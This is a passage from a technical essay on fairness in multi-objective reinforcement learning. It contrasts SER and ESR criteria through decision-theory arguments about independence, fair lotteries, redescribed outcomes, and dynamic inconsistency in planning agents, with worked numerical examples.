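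Epstein and Segal answer differently. Under their axiom, society favors a lottery only when it is indifferent between the alternatives. Once nature has drawn lots for genes, people no longer have equal claims to the best ones, so another draw could make things worse. They say the same about a policy of choosing people at random to swap healthy organs with the sick. This answer requires society to remember which lotteries have already taken place. Otherwise it would want to toss Diamond's coin again, a problem examined in a later section.

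Randomness in the starting state also matters for an SER agent, because E[G] averages over starting states. Suppose a taxi always picks up the nearer of two passengers. If the starting state is drawn so that each passenger is equally likely to be nearer, their expected returns are equal, and the rule is fair under SER even though the taxi never randomises. If the episode instead begins once their positions are fixed, the same rule gives everything to the nearer passenger. The designer therefore decides which chance events count towards fairness by choosing where an episode starts.

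Fleurbaey defends the ex post side by asking what a fully informed evaluator would say. Suppose a device for awarding a prize has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann, using the device is the same as giving her the prize. If it is Bob, an impartial evaluator should think the result just as good. The evaluation therefore doesn't depend on which name is written, and it shouldn't change if nobody can read the name. Fleurbaey argues that a coin is no different from a device with an unreadable name. Before the toss, Ann and Bob each believe they have an even chance, but the evaluator already knows that one of them is bound to lose.

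The argument does not apply to shared luck, where even an impartial evaluator can't tell whether both people will win or both will lose. In such cases, Fleurbaey would follow people's own expectations, which leads to the equal-equivalent under ESR.

Fleurbaey admits that the coin would still be preferable if Ann got the prize because she was "the niece of the king's butler". He responds that the example is incomplete, and that favouritism becomes acceptable if an earlier coin toss picked Ann. But Diamond's defenders can accept that, since Bob has already had his chance here. He also assumes that an outcome is equally good whether or not the loser had a chance of winning, which Diamond denies. His argument will persuade people who think a chance is only ignorance of the result, but not people who think Bob was owed a chance.

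Sharing chances can also lead to more deaths. Thomas Schelling observed that people will do more to rescue someone in grave danger than to prevent future deaths, even when prevention would save more people on average. Fleurbaey sees this as another conflict between the ex ante and ex post views. Suppose one person has a 20% chance of surviving and another has a 90% chance. A drone can raise the lower chance to 26% or the higher one to 100%. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and u is the sum of the square roots of the two people's returns, helping the person in greater danger scores higher under SER, by 1.459 to 1.447, although the expected number of survivors is then 1.16 instead of 1.20. Under ESR, the option with more expected survivors scores higher. Both choices are defensible, but a designer who uses SER should know that it can lower the expected number of survivors.

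### Objectives that are not people

The fairness defence mostly fails for the many agents whose objectives are things like speed, safety and energy use. Suppose a delivery robot with a single owner can be fast and unsafe or slow and safe. Tossing a coin between the two gives safety a "fair chance" only figuratively, because safety has no claim to anything. The chance that the robot could have been safe does not make a crash easier for anyone to accept.

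Epstein and Segal's axioms, which support SER between people, also support ESR for one person with several goals. Randomisation preference applies only when two people disagree about which lottery is better, which never happens if the owner is the only person affected. Their Pareto condition then makes society's ranking the same as the owner's, and they assume that the owner maximises expected utility.

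Sometimes objectives do stand in for people. Passengers may care most about speed, pedestrians about safety, and the company about the cost of energy. But a passenger also wants to arrive alive, so the average speed and the average safety score may not show what the passenger can expect. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that two people get from the whole vector return, it would be better to use:

W(E[u₁(G)], E[u₂(G)])

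This formula applies each person's utility function to every episode, as ESR does, and then combines the expectations with a concave W, as SER does. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a similar formula that Simon Grant and colleagues proposed for social choices. Suppose a passenger's utility is the lower of speed and safety. A coin toss between (4,0) and (0,4) is then worth nothing to the passenger, like the earlier toss for left or right shoes, and the first formula also gives it a value of zero. The formula therefore allows for fairness between people without treating an even chance of a fast crash or a slow, safe trip as equivalent to a decent journey.

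### Fairness research in reinforcement learning

Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues report in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility* (2026) that most work on fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning uses SER. For example, Debmalya Mandal and Jiarui Gan proposed axioms for a fair u under SER and showed that only the product of the expected returns, known as Nash social welfare, satisfies them. Umer Siddique and colleagues trained deep learning agents with a generalised Gini index, a weighted sum of the expected returns that gives the lowest one the most weight. Ziming Fan and colleagues, by contrast, optimised Nash social welfare under ESR in 2023.

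Chouaki and colleagues argue that fairness should often hold in every run. Power plants that supply a city's districts, for instance, need to serve all of them every day. In one of their examples, two cooperating agents can secure (5,5) or toss a coin between (11,0) and (0,11). With Nash social welfare, the coin toss scores 30.25 under SER but 0 under ESR, while the certain option scores 25 under both. The agents would need to share the coin, since each lopsided result requires them to choose different actions. If each agent tossed its own coin, they would sometimes choose the same action, the average would fall to (4.25, 4.25), and the certain option would score higher under SER too.

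The example is convincing against SER, but unlike Diamond's, it offers an equal split. If the only choices were (11,0), (0,11) and the coin, ESR would score all three at 0, so it would rank the coin no higher than always favouring the same district.

An earlier workshop version, *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, compares two actions. The first yields (5,2) or (3,4) with equal probability, and the second yields (8,0) or (1,7), also with equal probability. Under ESR, the first action scores higher, 11 to 3.5, although its average return of (4,3) is lower on both objectives than the second's (4.5, 3.5). Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the Pareto principle, and suggest that a principle based on the whole distribution of returns would suit ESR better than one based on averages.

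The 2026 paper also introduces Dec-EUPG, an algorithm for teams of agents that share the same vector reward. Each agent learns its own policy, which depends on what the agent has observed and the rewards the team has collected so far. At the end of an episode, each agent makes the actions it took more or less likely according to the utility of the team's total return. In deployment, an agent may not have access to its teammates' rewards, so Chouaki and colleagues add a version in which nearby agents share their totals.

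Dec-EUPG was tested on a grid where agents deliver supplies to different types of household. Each type is a separate objective, and the score is the product of the objectives. In one task, two agents could each supply two households, so the best result was (2,2), which scores 4, and Dec-EUPG came close to that. In another, three agents could supply nine households of three types, and Dec-EUPG averaged about 25. The equal result (3,3,3) scores 27, while (4,3,2) scores 24 and (4,4,1) scores 16.

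Chouaki and colleagues infer that the learned policies must be fair because their average is above 24. But the criterion is meant to guarantee fairness in every episode, which an average can't establish here. An average of 25 would also result if a third of the episodes ended in (3,3,3) and the rest in (4,3,2). The true share of equal results is probably higher than a third, since later rewards count for less in these scores.

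Most of the competing methods did poorly. Versions of a single-objective algorithm and of an existing method for fairness between agents failed to learn efficient policies. MOCAC, the ESR algorithm mentioned earlier, learned fastest when one controller ran the whole team, but failed when each agent learned separately. Chouaki and colleagues attribute this to the agents' estimates of future returns, which did not account for what their teammates were doing. In a further task with random rewards, agents that exchanged totals did better than agents that ignored past rewards, but somewhat worse than agents that knew the team's true total.

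Chouaki and colleagues included no fair SER algorithm among the competing methods, because they judged that such algorithms could not ensure fairness in a single run. The experiments therefore show that a team can learn to do well under ESR, but the argument that ESR is fairer rests on the worked examples. In the last task, walking robots carry a package and have two objectives, covering distance and keeping the package level. Dec-EUPG learned this task, but a central controller failed to. Chouaki and colleagues call the resulting policy fair, but "fair" here means only that the policy is a good compromise, since distance and balance cannot be treated unfairly.

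## Rewriting the outcomes so that independence holds

A defender of independence can agree that Machina's mother should toss a coin for the treat and still deny that she violates the axiom. She violates it only if "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the treat because her mother chose her" are the same outcome. If they are different outcomes, the toss is not a mixture of the two direct gifts, and independence does not require her to rank it equal to them. Suppose she assigns a utility of 1 to a direct gift and 1.41 to a gift decided by a fair toss, whichever child gets it. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.41, which matches its SER score under √x + √y, and she maximises expected utility by tossing the coin.

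### Broome's version

The philosopher John Broome developed this defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Broome doubts that an event that never happens can affect the value of one that does, so he counts the unfairness as part of the outcome that occurs. If a hospital simply gives its only kidney to Ann, Bob misses out on the kidney and is also treated unfairly. Similarly, in Allais's gambles, winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so it is a worse outcome than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once the outcomes include this regret, the usual choices no longer conflict with expected utility theory.

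Broome also has a theory of why the toss is fair. On this theory, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength (Sharadin 2016, *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*). A kidney can't be divided, so a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims serves as a substitute. This lottery can differ from the one SER would pick. If Ann and Bob have equal claims, Broome's theory implies that a fair coin should decide, even when Ann would get 5 from winning and Bob only 4. SER with √x + √y gives Ann a 5/9 probability of winning, because she has more to gain.

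Broome saw that redescription needs a limit. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences go in a circle, which violates transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so he is really ranking four outcomes. If that reply is always available, nobody can violate transitivity.

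Broome counts two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His alternative allows any distinction but requires indifference when the difference gives no reason for a preference. Both approaches require someone to judge which preferences are reasonable before applying the axioms. This is a problem for those who agree with David Hume that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent.

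The kidney case passes Broome's test because fairness to Bob is a reason to prefer the toss. The mining case fails it because a ton of the second mineral is no better or worse for having come from a site picked at random, so the company can't use this defence for its SER agent.

### The couple and the job offer

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a couple who prefer Boston to Atlanta but plan to choose Atlanta if a likely job offer in California falls through. In an online discussion of his work, one commenter made a version of the move that does not mention fairness, replying that the couple would satisfy independence if their shared utility depended on whether the offer arrived.

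The commenter gives Bob utilities of 0 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California, and gives Alice 0.3 for Atlanta and 0 for the other two. (The comment attaches Alice's 0.3 to California instead of Atlanta, apparently by mistake.) The couple use Bob's utilities if the offer arrives and Alice's if it does not. Without the offer, Atlanta scores 0.3 and Boston scores 0, so the couple plan on Atlanta.

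This gives the right plan when an offer is likely, but it fails when the probability changes. Applying √x + √y to Bob's and Alice's expected utilities reproduces the couple's original preferences:

| Chance of an offer | SER score, Atlanta as fallback | SER score, Boston as fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.548 | 0.707 |
| 2% | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| 5% | 0.757 | 0.725 |
| 80% | 1.139 | 0.949 |

The couple switch from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of an offer passes 1 in 31, or about 3%, but under the commenter's proposal they never switch. Both plans lead to California if the offer arrives, so if the probability of an offer is p, Atlanta's expected utility is higher by (1 − p) × 0.3. Changing p changes the size of this advantage but not which city has it, and the same is true for any utilities that depend only on the city and on whether the offer arrived.

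Treating "no offer was ever possible" as a third event would fix the first row of the table, but only a utility that depends on the probability itself can account for the couple choosing differently at 2% and 5%. The commenter would probably reject such a utility, because they objected to preferences that change with the agent's own beliefs and argued that agents care about events in the world. The proposal therefore doesn't explain the couple's original preferences, since it gives them different ones.

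### If every difference counts

Suppose that a difference in probabilities may always count as a difference in outcomes. Take any rule V that gives each lottery L a score, and label every outcome x with the lottery it came from. Then define the utility of a labelled outcome as

v(x, L) = V(L).

Every outcome of L now has utility V(L), so the expected utility of L is also V(L). For SER, (5,0) has utility 2.236 when it is certain and 2.995 when it comes from a fair coin between (5,0) and (0,4). The construction also works for an agent that prefers a 37% chance of (5,0) to a 36% chance, a 38% chance or certainty, and if this agent counts as satisfying independence, the axiom rules out nothing.

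The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. One is to restrict what may go into an outcome, as Broome does, or to allow extra detail only when it makes the agent's preferences as a whole simpler to describe. The other is to accept that expected utility theory rules nothing out and use it only to organise descriptions of what someone believes and wants. This doesn't help a designer decide whether SER is a mistake, because any behaviour would satisfy the theory.

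Redescribing the outcomes also causes trouble for the theorem that relies on the axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent has preferences over every lottery over the possible outcomes. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of those lotteries yields it with certainty, which is impossible because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. Savage's version of the theory has the same difficulty because it makes what Broome calls the rectangular field assumption, that there is an option for every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. If "drinking lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, some option must yield it when the weather is cold.

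The philosopher James Dreier has argued that preferences over nonsensical options are not such an important problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, results close to Savage's are possible without the full assumption. These responses are more promising for a modest redescription than for labels that name the whole lottery. An outcome labelled "from L" can occur only in L, so its label would be wrong in any mixture of L with a different lottery. Independence is a condition on mixtures, so with these labels it would have nothing to apply to.

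The problem with a modest label is that it does not reproduce SER. Suppose the hospital tosses one coin to decide whether to hold a fair toss for the kidney or give it straight to Ann. If a kidney is worth 1.41 after a fair toss and 1 otherwise, the expected utility is 1.21. SER uses only the overall chances, which are three-quarters for Ann and one-quarter for Bob, and gives 1.37. The values differ because the label records only whether a fair toss took place, while SER depends on each person's chance of winning before the first toss.

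### Valuing chances directly

Some philosophers share Broome's view that the toss is reasonable but accept that it breaks the usual axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, argue that a theory should explain what about the lottery makes its outcomes fair, not just label one outcome fair and another unfair. They also object to inventing a separate property for each awkward case, such as fairness for Diamond's and regret for Allais's.

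Their explanation is that in both cases people care about what could have happened. They build on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of an option is the average value of the ways it could turn out, given that the agent chooses it. For the kidney:

value of the toss = ½ × value of (Ann gets it and there was a toss) + ½ × value of (Bob gets it and there was a toss)

Jeffrey's theory does not require the first value on the right to equal the value of Ann getting the kidney without a toss. Bradley and Stefánsson then describe the toss as a pair of conditionals: Ann would get the kidney if the coin landed heads, and Bob would get it if the coin landed tails. When Ann wins, it is still true that Bob would have won on tails, and that fact can have value. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) applies the same theory to the fair distribution of chances.

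This approach separates two ideas that Samuelson conflated in his argument for independence. The first, which Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, is that only what actually happens matters, so if Ann has won on heads, it makes no difference who would have won on tails. The second, separability, is that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. Either can hold without the other. Given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, an agent maximises expected utility in the standard sense if and only if both hold. Bradley and Stefánsson think rationality requires neither.

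They say that their theory is not empty because preferences over these conditionals must still satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. The axioms limit how the values of complicated prospects fit together, but they let people care about unrealised possibilities in any way they like. In a lottery with 100 tickets, for example, someone could care that exactly 37 would have won. The theory explains Diamond's preference better than a bare label does, but it would also allow the agent who loves chances of exactly 37%.

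A related proposal gives value to the chances themselves. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine Chance Neutrality, the principle that once you take it as given that something happened, or didn't, you should not care how likely it was. They prove that if people also match their degrees of belief to the known chances, Chance Neutrality implies that the value of a chance is proportional to its size, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Anyone who thinks Bob is better off for having had a chance, even after losing, rejects Chance Neutrality.

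Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that chances of a good have diminishing marginal value, so that a half chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as a certain kidney. Two half chances are then worth more than one certainty, so tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it to one patient outright. The same hypothesis explains why many people prefer known odds. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a one-third chance of winning, while a bet on black has a chance between zero and two-thirds. If extra chance is worth less the more one already has, a known one-third chance is better than a chance that could be anywhere in that range.

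*In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (Stefánsson 2023) defends a principle with a similar effect: other things being equal, it is better to raise the survival chance of the person more likely to die. SER implies the same if u is a sum of square roots, as in the rescue drone example.

These views support violating independence, but they do not support SER. SER gives a chance of a large amount the same score as the certainty of a smaller one when the expected amounts are equal, so a half chance of two treats for Ann scores the same as one treat for certain. If two treats are worth twice as much as one, and a half chance of getting them is worth more than half as much as getting them for certain, Ann should prefer the gamble. A theory that values chances in this way needs one function for amounts and another for probabilities, and SER has only u.

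Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to give up the independence axiom or include the chances in the descriptions of the outcomes. The choice may only change how we describe a person's preferences, but it matters more in reinforcement learning, where someone has to compute the reward.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Adding the running total of rewards to the state turns an ESR agent into an ordinary reward maximiser. This doesn't work for SER, because the expected total of any reward based on the history is linear in the probabilities of episodes. If the history records only whether the agent chose A or B, then choosing between them with a fair coin can't have a higher expected total than both A and B.

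If the agent tosses a physical coin that its sensors can detect, the toss is part of the history, and the designer can reward it. Such a reward function implements Broome's redescription and satisfies independence. But most stochastic policies sample their actions internally, so an episode in which the agent chose A looks the same whether the probability of A was 5/9 or 99/100.

To reproduce SER, the reward must therefore take the policy as a second input. Write π for the policy, J for its expected return E[G], and G(h) for the vector return of a history h. One suitable total, wherever u is differentiable, is

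R(h, π) = u(J) + ∇u(J) · (G(h) − J),

where ∇u(J) lists how much one more unit of each objective would add to the score at J. The differences G(h) − J average to zero, so the expected total is u(J), the SER score. In the running example, the same two histories earn different amounts under different policies:

| Probability of choosing A | Total for A | Total for B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
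| 1/2 | 3.079 | 2.912 | 2.995 |
| 5/9 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 9/10 | 2.555 | 4.539 | 2.754 |

When the agent nearly always chooses A, the second objective is scarce and choosing B earns far more. At the best mixture, the two choices earn the same. The designer has to recalculate these totals as the mixture changes. If they stayed fixed at their values for the fair coin, A would earn more than B, so the agent would learn to always choose A and its SER score would fall to 2.236.

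ESR's reward is a fixed function of the past, so anyone with a log of the episode can calculate it, and two agents with different policies get the same reward for the same log. R(h, π) also depends on episodes that could have happened but didn't, so the log is not enough to calculate it. Each time the policy changes, the designer has to recalculate the rewards for old episodes before reusing them.

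If the designer wrote J into the state at the start of each episode and gave a reward of u(J) at the end, the reward would look like a function of the history again. But suppose a coin picks between an "always A" agent and an "always B" agent, each labelled with its own J. Their rewards average 2.118, while SER applies u to the average return of the whole arrangement, (2.5, 2), and gives 2.995. To match that score, the designer would have to change both labels to (2.5, 2), and the arrangement would no longer be a mixture of the two original agents.

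## Does the agent abandon its own plans?

The independence axiom is about preferences between lotteries at a single moment. An agent that acts over several steps can reconsider its options after some chance events have occurred, and an SER agent may then prefer to depart from its original plan. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency if nothing unforeseen has happened.

### The running example as a decision tree

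Suppose a fair coin is tossed before the agent acts. On heads, the agent gets (5,0) and the episode ends. On tails, it chooses between A, which yields (5,0), and B, which yields (0,4), and it may randomise between them. Let q be the probability that it chooses B on tails, with u(x,y) = √x + √y as before.

Seen from the start, the average return is

½(5, 0) + ½(5(1−q), 4q) = (5 − 2.5q, 2q),

which scores √(5 − 2.5q) + √(2q). The score peaks where its derivative is zero, so that 2.5/√(5 − 2.5q) = 2/√(2q). Squaring and rearranging gives 12.5q = 20 − 10q, so q = 8/9. This gives the same average return, (25/9, 16/9), and the same score, 3, as the best mixture of A and B.

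Suppose the coin has landed tails and the agent recalculates its best choice. Only the tails branch is left, with an average return of (5(1−q), 4q). The derivative of its score is zero when 5/√(5(1−q)) = 4/√(4q). This gives 100q = 80(1−q), so q = 4/9.

Both calculations give 4/9 as the best overall chance of B. Before the coin is tossed, the agent plans to choose B with probability 8/9 after tails, because tails comes up only half the time. Once tails has come up, the heads branch drops out of the calculation, and the best probability of choosing B falls to 4/9. If the agent acts on this new calculation, its average return from the start is (35/9, 8/9), which scores about 2.915, compared with 3 for the original plan.

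The loss is larger if the agent cannot randomise. At the start, planning on B scores 2.995 and planning on A scores 2.236. After tails, A scores 2.236 and B scores 2, so the agent switches to A and loses about a quarter of the score it planned for.

This is the earlier violation of independence spread over two steps. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* presents Mark Machina's general version. The agent gets C with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between A and B. If it prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C, it will plan to choose B and then choose A if it gets to choose.

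An ESR agent keeps to its plan in this tree. Its score from the start is ½√5 + ½((1−q)√5 + 2q), which is highest at q = 0, and q = 0 is also best after tails.

### Forgotten rewards and ignored branches

An agent can also abandon its plan because it has forgotten rewards it has already received. The agent in the coin example has received nothing when it reaches the choice, so this isn't why it changes its plan. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example without chance. The agent receives (1,0) in the first state and moves to a second, where it can take (2,20) or (3,1). The utility function is √(x² + 1) + y/20. From the first state, the totals are (3,20) and (4,1), and (4,1) is slightly better. From the second state, counting only what is still to come, (2,20) is better than (3,1).

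Rodriguez-Soto shows that the same thing can happen under ESR when the utility function is x² + y² and the agent chooses between (0,6) and (4,4).

| Criterion | Reward in the second state | Score from the first state | Score from the second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SER | (2, 20) | 4.162 | 3.236 |
| SER | (3, 1) | 4.173 | 3.212 |
| ESR | (0, 6) | 37 | 36 |
| ESR | (4, 4) | 41 | 32 |

Randomising doesn't help in either example, so no policy is best from both states. But if the agent adds the (1,0) it has already received to the returns that follow, it makes the same comparison in the second state as in the first and keeps to its plan.

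A formula separates the two causes. Suppose the agent reaches some state with probability p, having collected r on average on the way there, and expects a further f from then on. Let m be what all the episodes that miss this state contribute to the average return. Ignoring discounting, the SER score from the start is

u(m + p(r + f)).

An agent that recalculates at a later state uses u(f), and one that also remembers its past rewards uses u(r + f). Remembering is enough to keep the agent to its original plan if it was certain to reach that state, because then p = 1 and m = 0. In the coin example, r is zero, but p is ½ and m is (2.5, 0), so the agent goes wrong by ignoring the branch that did not occur.

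Ignoring these branches does not change the agent's choice under ESR, because their terms cancel when the agent compares its options. An ESR agent that keeps a running total therefore has no reason to depart from its plan, but an SER agent may still have a reason to do so.

Rodriguez-Soto calls policies that are best at the start but not later "contradictory", and describes three dangers for algorithms that consider only the start:

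- They will choose a policy that is best only at the start over one that is best everywhere else.
- They cannot tell a policy that is best only at the start from one that is best everywhere.
- They do not reveal that a utility function has no policy that is best everywhere, in which case the designer might want to change the function.

The last suggestion is too drastic for his own examples, where the designer can keep the utility function and add a running total to the state. But a running total changes nothing in the coin example, so the designer has to decide whether to judge the agent from the start or from its current state.

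He also says that contradictory policies arise only in problems with several objectives, but another of his examples has just one. An ESR agent receives 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. The utility function rises steeply between 10 and 20 and less steeply above that. When the initial 10 is counted, the gamble has an expected utility of 300 and the certain reward 290. When only rewards from the second state onward are counted, the figures are 155 and 181. A nonlinear utility function is therefore enough to cause the problem if the agent forgets the reward it has already received.

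### Which utility functions avoid both problems

Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 6 is the result, described earlier, that some deterministic policy is best under SER from every state if u is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum (plus, possibly, a constant). Theorem 7 adds that with such a u, any policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach. (The theorem's wording covers every state that any policy could reach. The proof covers only the states that this policy visits, and a policy can act badly in the others without lowering its score.)

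The formula above shows why these functions work. With weights w, the weighted sum is w·m + p(w·r) + p(w·f). The first two terms are the same whatever the agent does next, so it should maximize w·f. Its past rewards and the other branches don't affect that choice.

These are also the functions that satisfy independence under SER, provided u is continuous. Rodriguez-Soto proves only that they are sufficient for a policy that is best everywhere. Machina's tree shows why an agent with any other continuous u is at risk, since each violation of independence creates a case where the agent's later choice can differ from its plan. Rodriguez-Soto can extend the two theorems to ESR only for a weighted sum plus a constant, and the single-objective example shows that a strictly increasing function is not enough under ESR.

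### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied inconsistent plans in consumers whose tastes change over time. Peter Hammond later gave a simple example, which Lotito uses to distinguish three kinds of agent. Someone is considering whether to take an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm. Their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But anyone who starts will no longer want to stop.

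- A naive agent chooses whatever looks best at each step. It starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. It never starts.
- A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out even when it would now prefer something else. It starts and then stops.

In the coin example, they do as follows:

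| Agent | Planned chance of B on tails | Actual chance of B on tails | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8/9 | 4/9 | 2.915 |
| Sophisticated | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2.915 |
| Resolute | 8/9 | 8/9 | 3 |

The sophisticated agent does no better than the naive one because it has no earlier decision to adjust. Suppose that before the toss, all three agents could take a guaranteed (3.3, 1.3), which scores 2.957. The sophisticated agent accepts because it knows it would get only 2.915 by continuing. The naive agent declines because it expects 3, but gets 2.915. The resolute agent also declines and gets 3.

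Someone who can predict a naive agent's changes of mind may be able to profit from them, which is the subject of the next section. A later section returns to whether resolute choice is rational, or even possible.

### From consistent planning to independence

Hammond turned the problem into an argument for the independence axiom. As he recalls in Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), he had been uneasy because an allocation that is egalitarian in people's expectations would rarely be egalitarian once the outcomes were known. In 1980, he realised that his earlier work on consistent planning also applied to decision trees with chance nodes, where it would imply independence. He concluded that a consistent planner has to take an ex post approach, which here means ESR.

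The argument needs three assumptions, which Bradley and Stefánsson set out in their paper on fairness and dynamic consistency:

- Reduction: the agent ranks plans as it ranks the lotteries they produce.
- Consequentialism: a choice depends only on what can still happen. (The word has a different meaning in moral philosophy.)
- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it chose at the start.

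Suppose an agent prefers A to B and faces Machina's tree, where it gets C with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between A and B. If it reaches the choice, consequentialism implies that it takes A, as it would if C had never been possible. Since it carries out its plans, it must have planned to take A. By reduction, it therefore prefers the mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. The same reasoning works for every C and every p above zero, which gives the independence axiom.

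Howard Raiffa made a similar case in 1968 with a story that Lotito retells. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get some prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. You have to announce at 8:55 which you would choose, then you draw at 9:00 and make the choice at 9:05. Raiffa asks whether your choice should depend on what Q is, and whether your announcement should differ from your later choice. Anyone who answers no to both questions has accepted independence for this case, and cannot choose as most people do in Allais's problem.

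An SER agent's plan to choose A or B can depend on what heads pays. In the coin example, it plans to choose B with probability 8/9 when heads pays (5,0), but it would always plan to choose A if heads paid (0,4).

The argument shows that an SER agent with a nonlinear u must give up at least one of the three assumptions. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency, and the resolute agent gives up consequentialism. The sophisticated agent gives up reduction, because it would choose B with probability 8/9 if it had to decide before the toss but only with probability 4/9 if it decides afterwards. The argument's force therefore depends on how bad it is to give up each assumption.

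### Tossing the coin again

Hammond's argument is also a problem for Machina's fair-minded mother. After her coin lands, she again has one treat and two children. Fleurbaey objects that another toss would always seem fairer than handing over the treat, which is absurd.

A naive SER agent has the same problem even without the first coin. Suppose it chooses between A and B with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9, and the draw selects A. Taking A now scores 2.236, while a new draw scores 3. A new draw would also score higher than taking B if the draw had selected B. If the agent can redraw without penalty and reconsiders after each draw, it never acts.

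Machina replied in 1989 that the agent is wrong to treat each decision as if it were the first. A risk that the agent has already run is gone in the sense that the agent has borne it, "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". At a later choice, the agent should therefore put the whole original lottery back into its calculation, including the branches that did not occur. In the coin example, this means using

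u((2.5, 0) + ½(5(1−q), 4q))

after tails, and the answer is again 8/9. Lotito treats agents of this kind as resolute choosers under another description. The difference is in how they see the later choice. A resolute agent may carry out its plan against its present preference, while Machina's agent still prefers the plan.

Remembering the first draw also stops the endless redrawing. If the agent would draw again only when the first draw selects A, B's overall probability rises from 4/9 to 56/81 and the score falls from 3 to 2.905. If it would draw again whatever happened, the overall probabilities stay the same, so the extra draw gains nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar point about tossing a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets a prize. If heads means Bob wins and the decision maker tosses again after heads, Ann's overall chance is three-quarters and Bob's is one-quarter.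 They also think it plausible that Bob owns the prize once the coin lands in his favour, and that Ann then has no claim to it.

Epstein and Segal also let decisions depend on the past, which reconciles a concern for equal chances with consistent planning. Including the past in the description of outcomes instead would formally save consequentialism, but Fleurbaey notes that the condition would then constrain choices very little, as happened with independence when every difference between lotteries could count as a difference in outcomes.

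A harder question for Machina's reply is how far back the agent has to remember. Hammond raises this problem for the view that population policy should maximise average utility per person. A planner who holds this view can stay consistent only by keeping track of everyone who has lived since the origin of *Homo sapiens*. An SER agent likewise needs a starting point for counting the branches that did not occur. The answer is 8/9 if it starts counting at the coin toss and 4/9 if it starts after the toss. Machina's reply requires the agent to keep to one starting point but does not specify which. For an artificial agent, the designer again makes this choice by deciding where an episode begins, and that choice still has to be justified.

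### Chances as lasting benefits

Bradley and Stefánsson give a reason beyond consistency for carrying out the plan. In their example, a decision maker can give a prize directly to Ann, or toss a coin to decide whether Bob or Cleo gets it. Tossing the coin slightly reduces the prize's value to the winner. Say the prize is worth 1 to Ann, but only 0.9 to whoever wins the toss. If u is the sum of the square roots of the three people's returns, giving the prize to Ann scores 1 under SER and tossing the coin scores 1.34. But once the coin has landed in Bob's favour, giving him the prize scores only 0.95, so the decision maker would rather give it to Ann. A sophisticated decision maker would foresee this and never toss the coin.

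Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, since people use coins to treat one another fairly all the time. They think the toss benefits Bob and Cleo by giving each a chance, and that part of this benefit lasts however the coin lands. The decision maker would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result. So even after the toss, someone who values fair chances can see that following the coin is best. Because they also foresee this, they can be both sophisticated and resolute. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this "wise choice".

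This is plausible, because Cleo has a real chance only if the decision maker will follow the coin. But the defence does not cover every violation of independence, and Bradley and Stefánsson do not claim that it does. They consider a version of Allais's problem in which people choose after learning that they might still win the million dollars. Someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can now do so by taking the certain million, whatever would have happened on the other tickets, and the risk already run gives them no reason to gamble instead. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore advise such a person to plan on the certain million from the start, which means giving up reduction rather than consequentialism. They reach a similar conclusion about people who prefer known odds to unknown ones.

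SER gives the heads branch the same weight whether the objectives are people with claims or tons of two minerals. For a mining company that will run the policy only once, the lasting-benefit defence gives no reason to choose B with probability 8/9 after tails, because the first mineral the company might have received on heads is no use to it now.

The company has a better reason to count the branches that did not occur today if it runs the policy every day and pools the results, as in the long-run defence of SER. Those branches then occur on other days and contribute to the pooled result.

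### When a trained agent meets the problem

The discussion so far assumes that the agent evaluates its options again at the later choice, but many trained agents don't. A trained policy may be just a table or a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. If training adjusts these probabilities to maximise the SER score from the start, the entry for tails ends up at 8/9. When the coin lands tails, the agent draws an action with those probabilities, without evaluating its options again. It behaves like a resolute agent, but it has no later preference to resist.

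In a finite environment, such an agent does not need memory either, by Rodriguez-Soto's earlier result.

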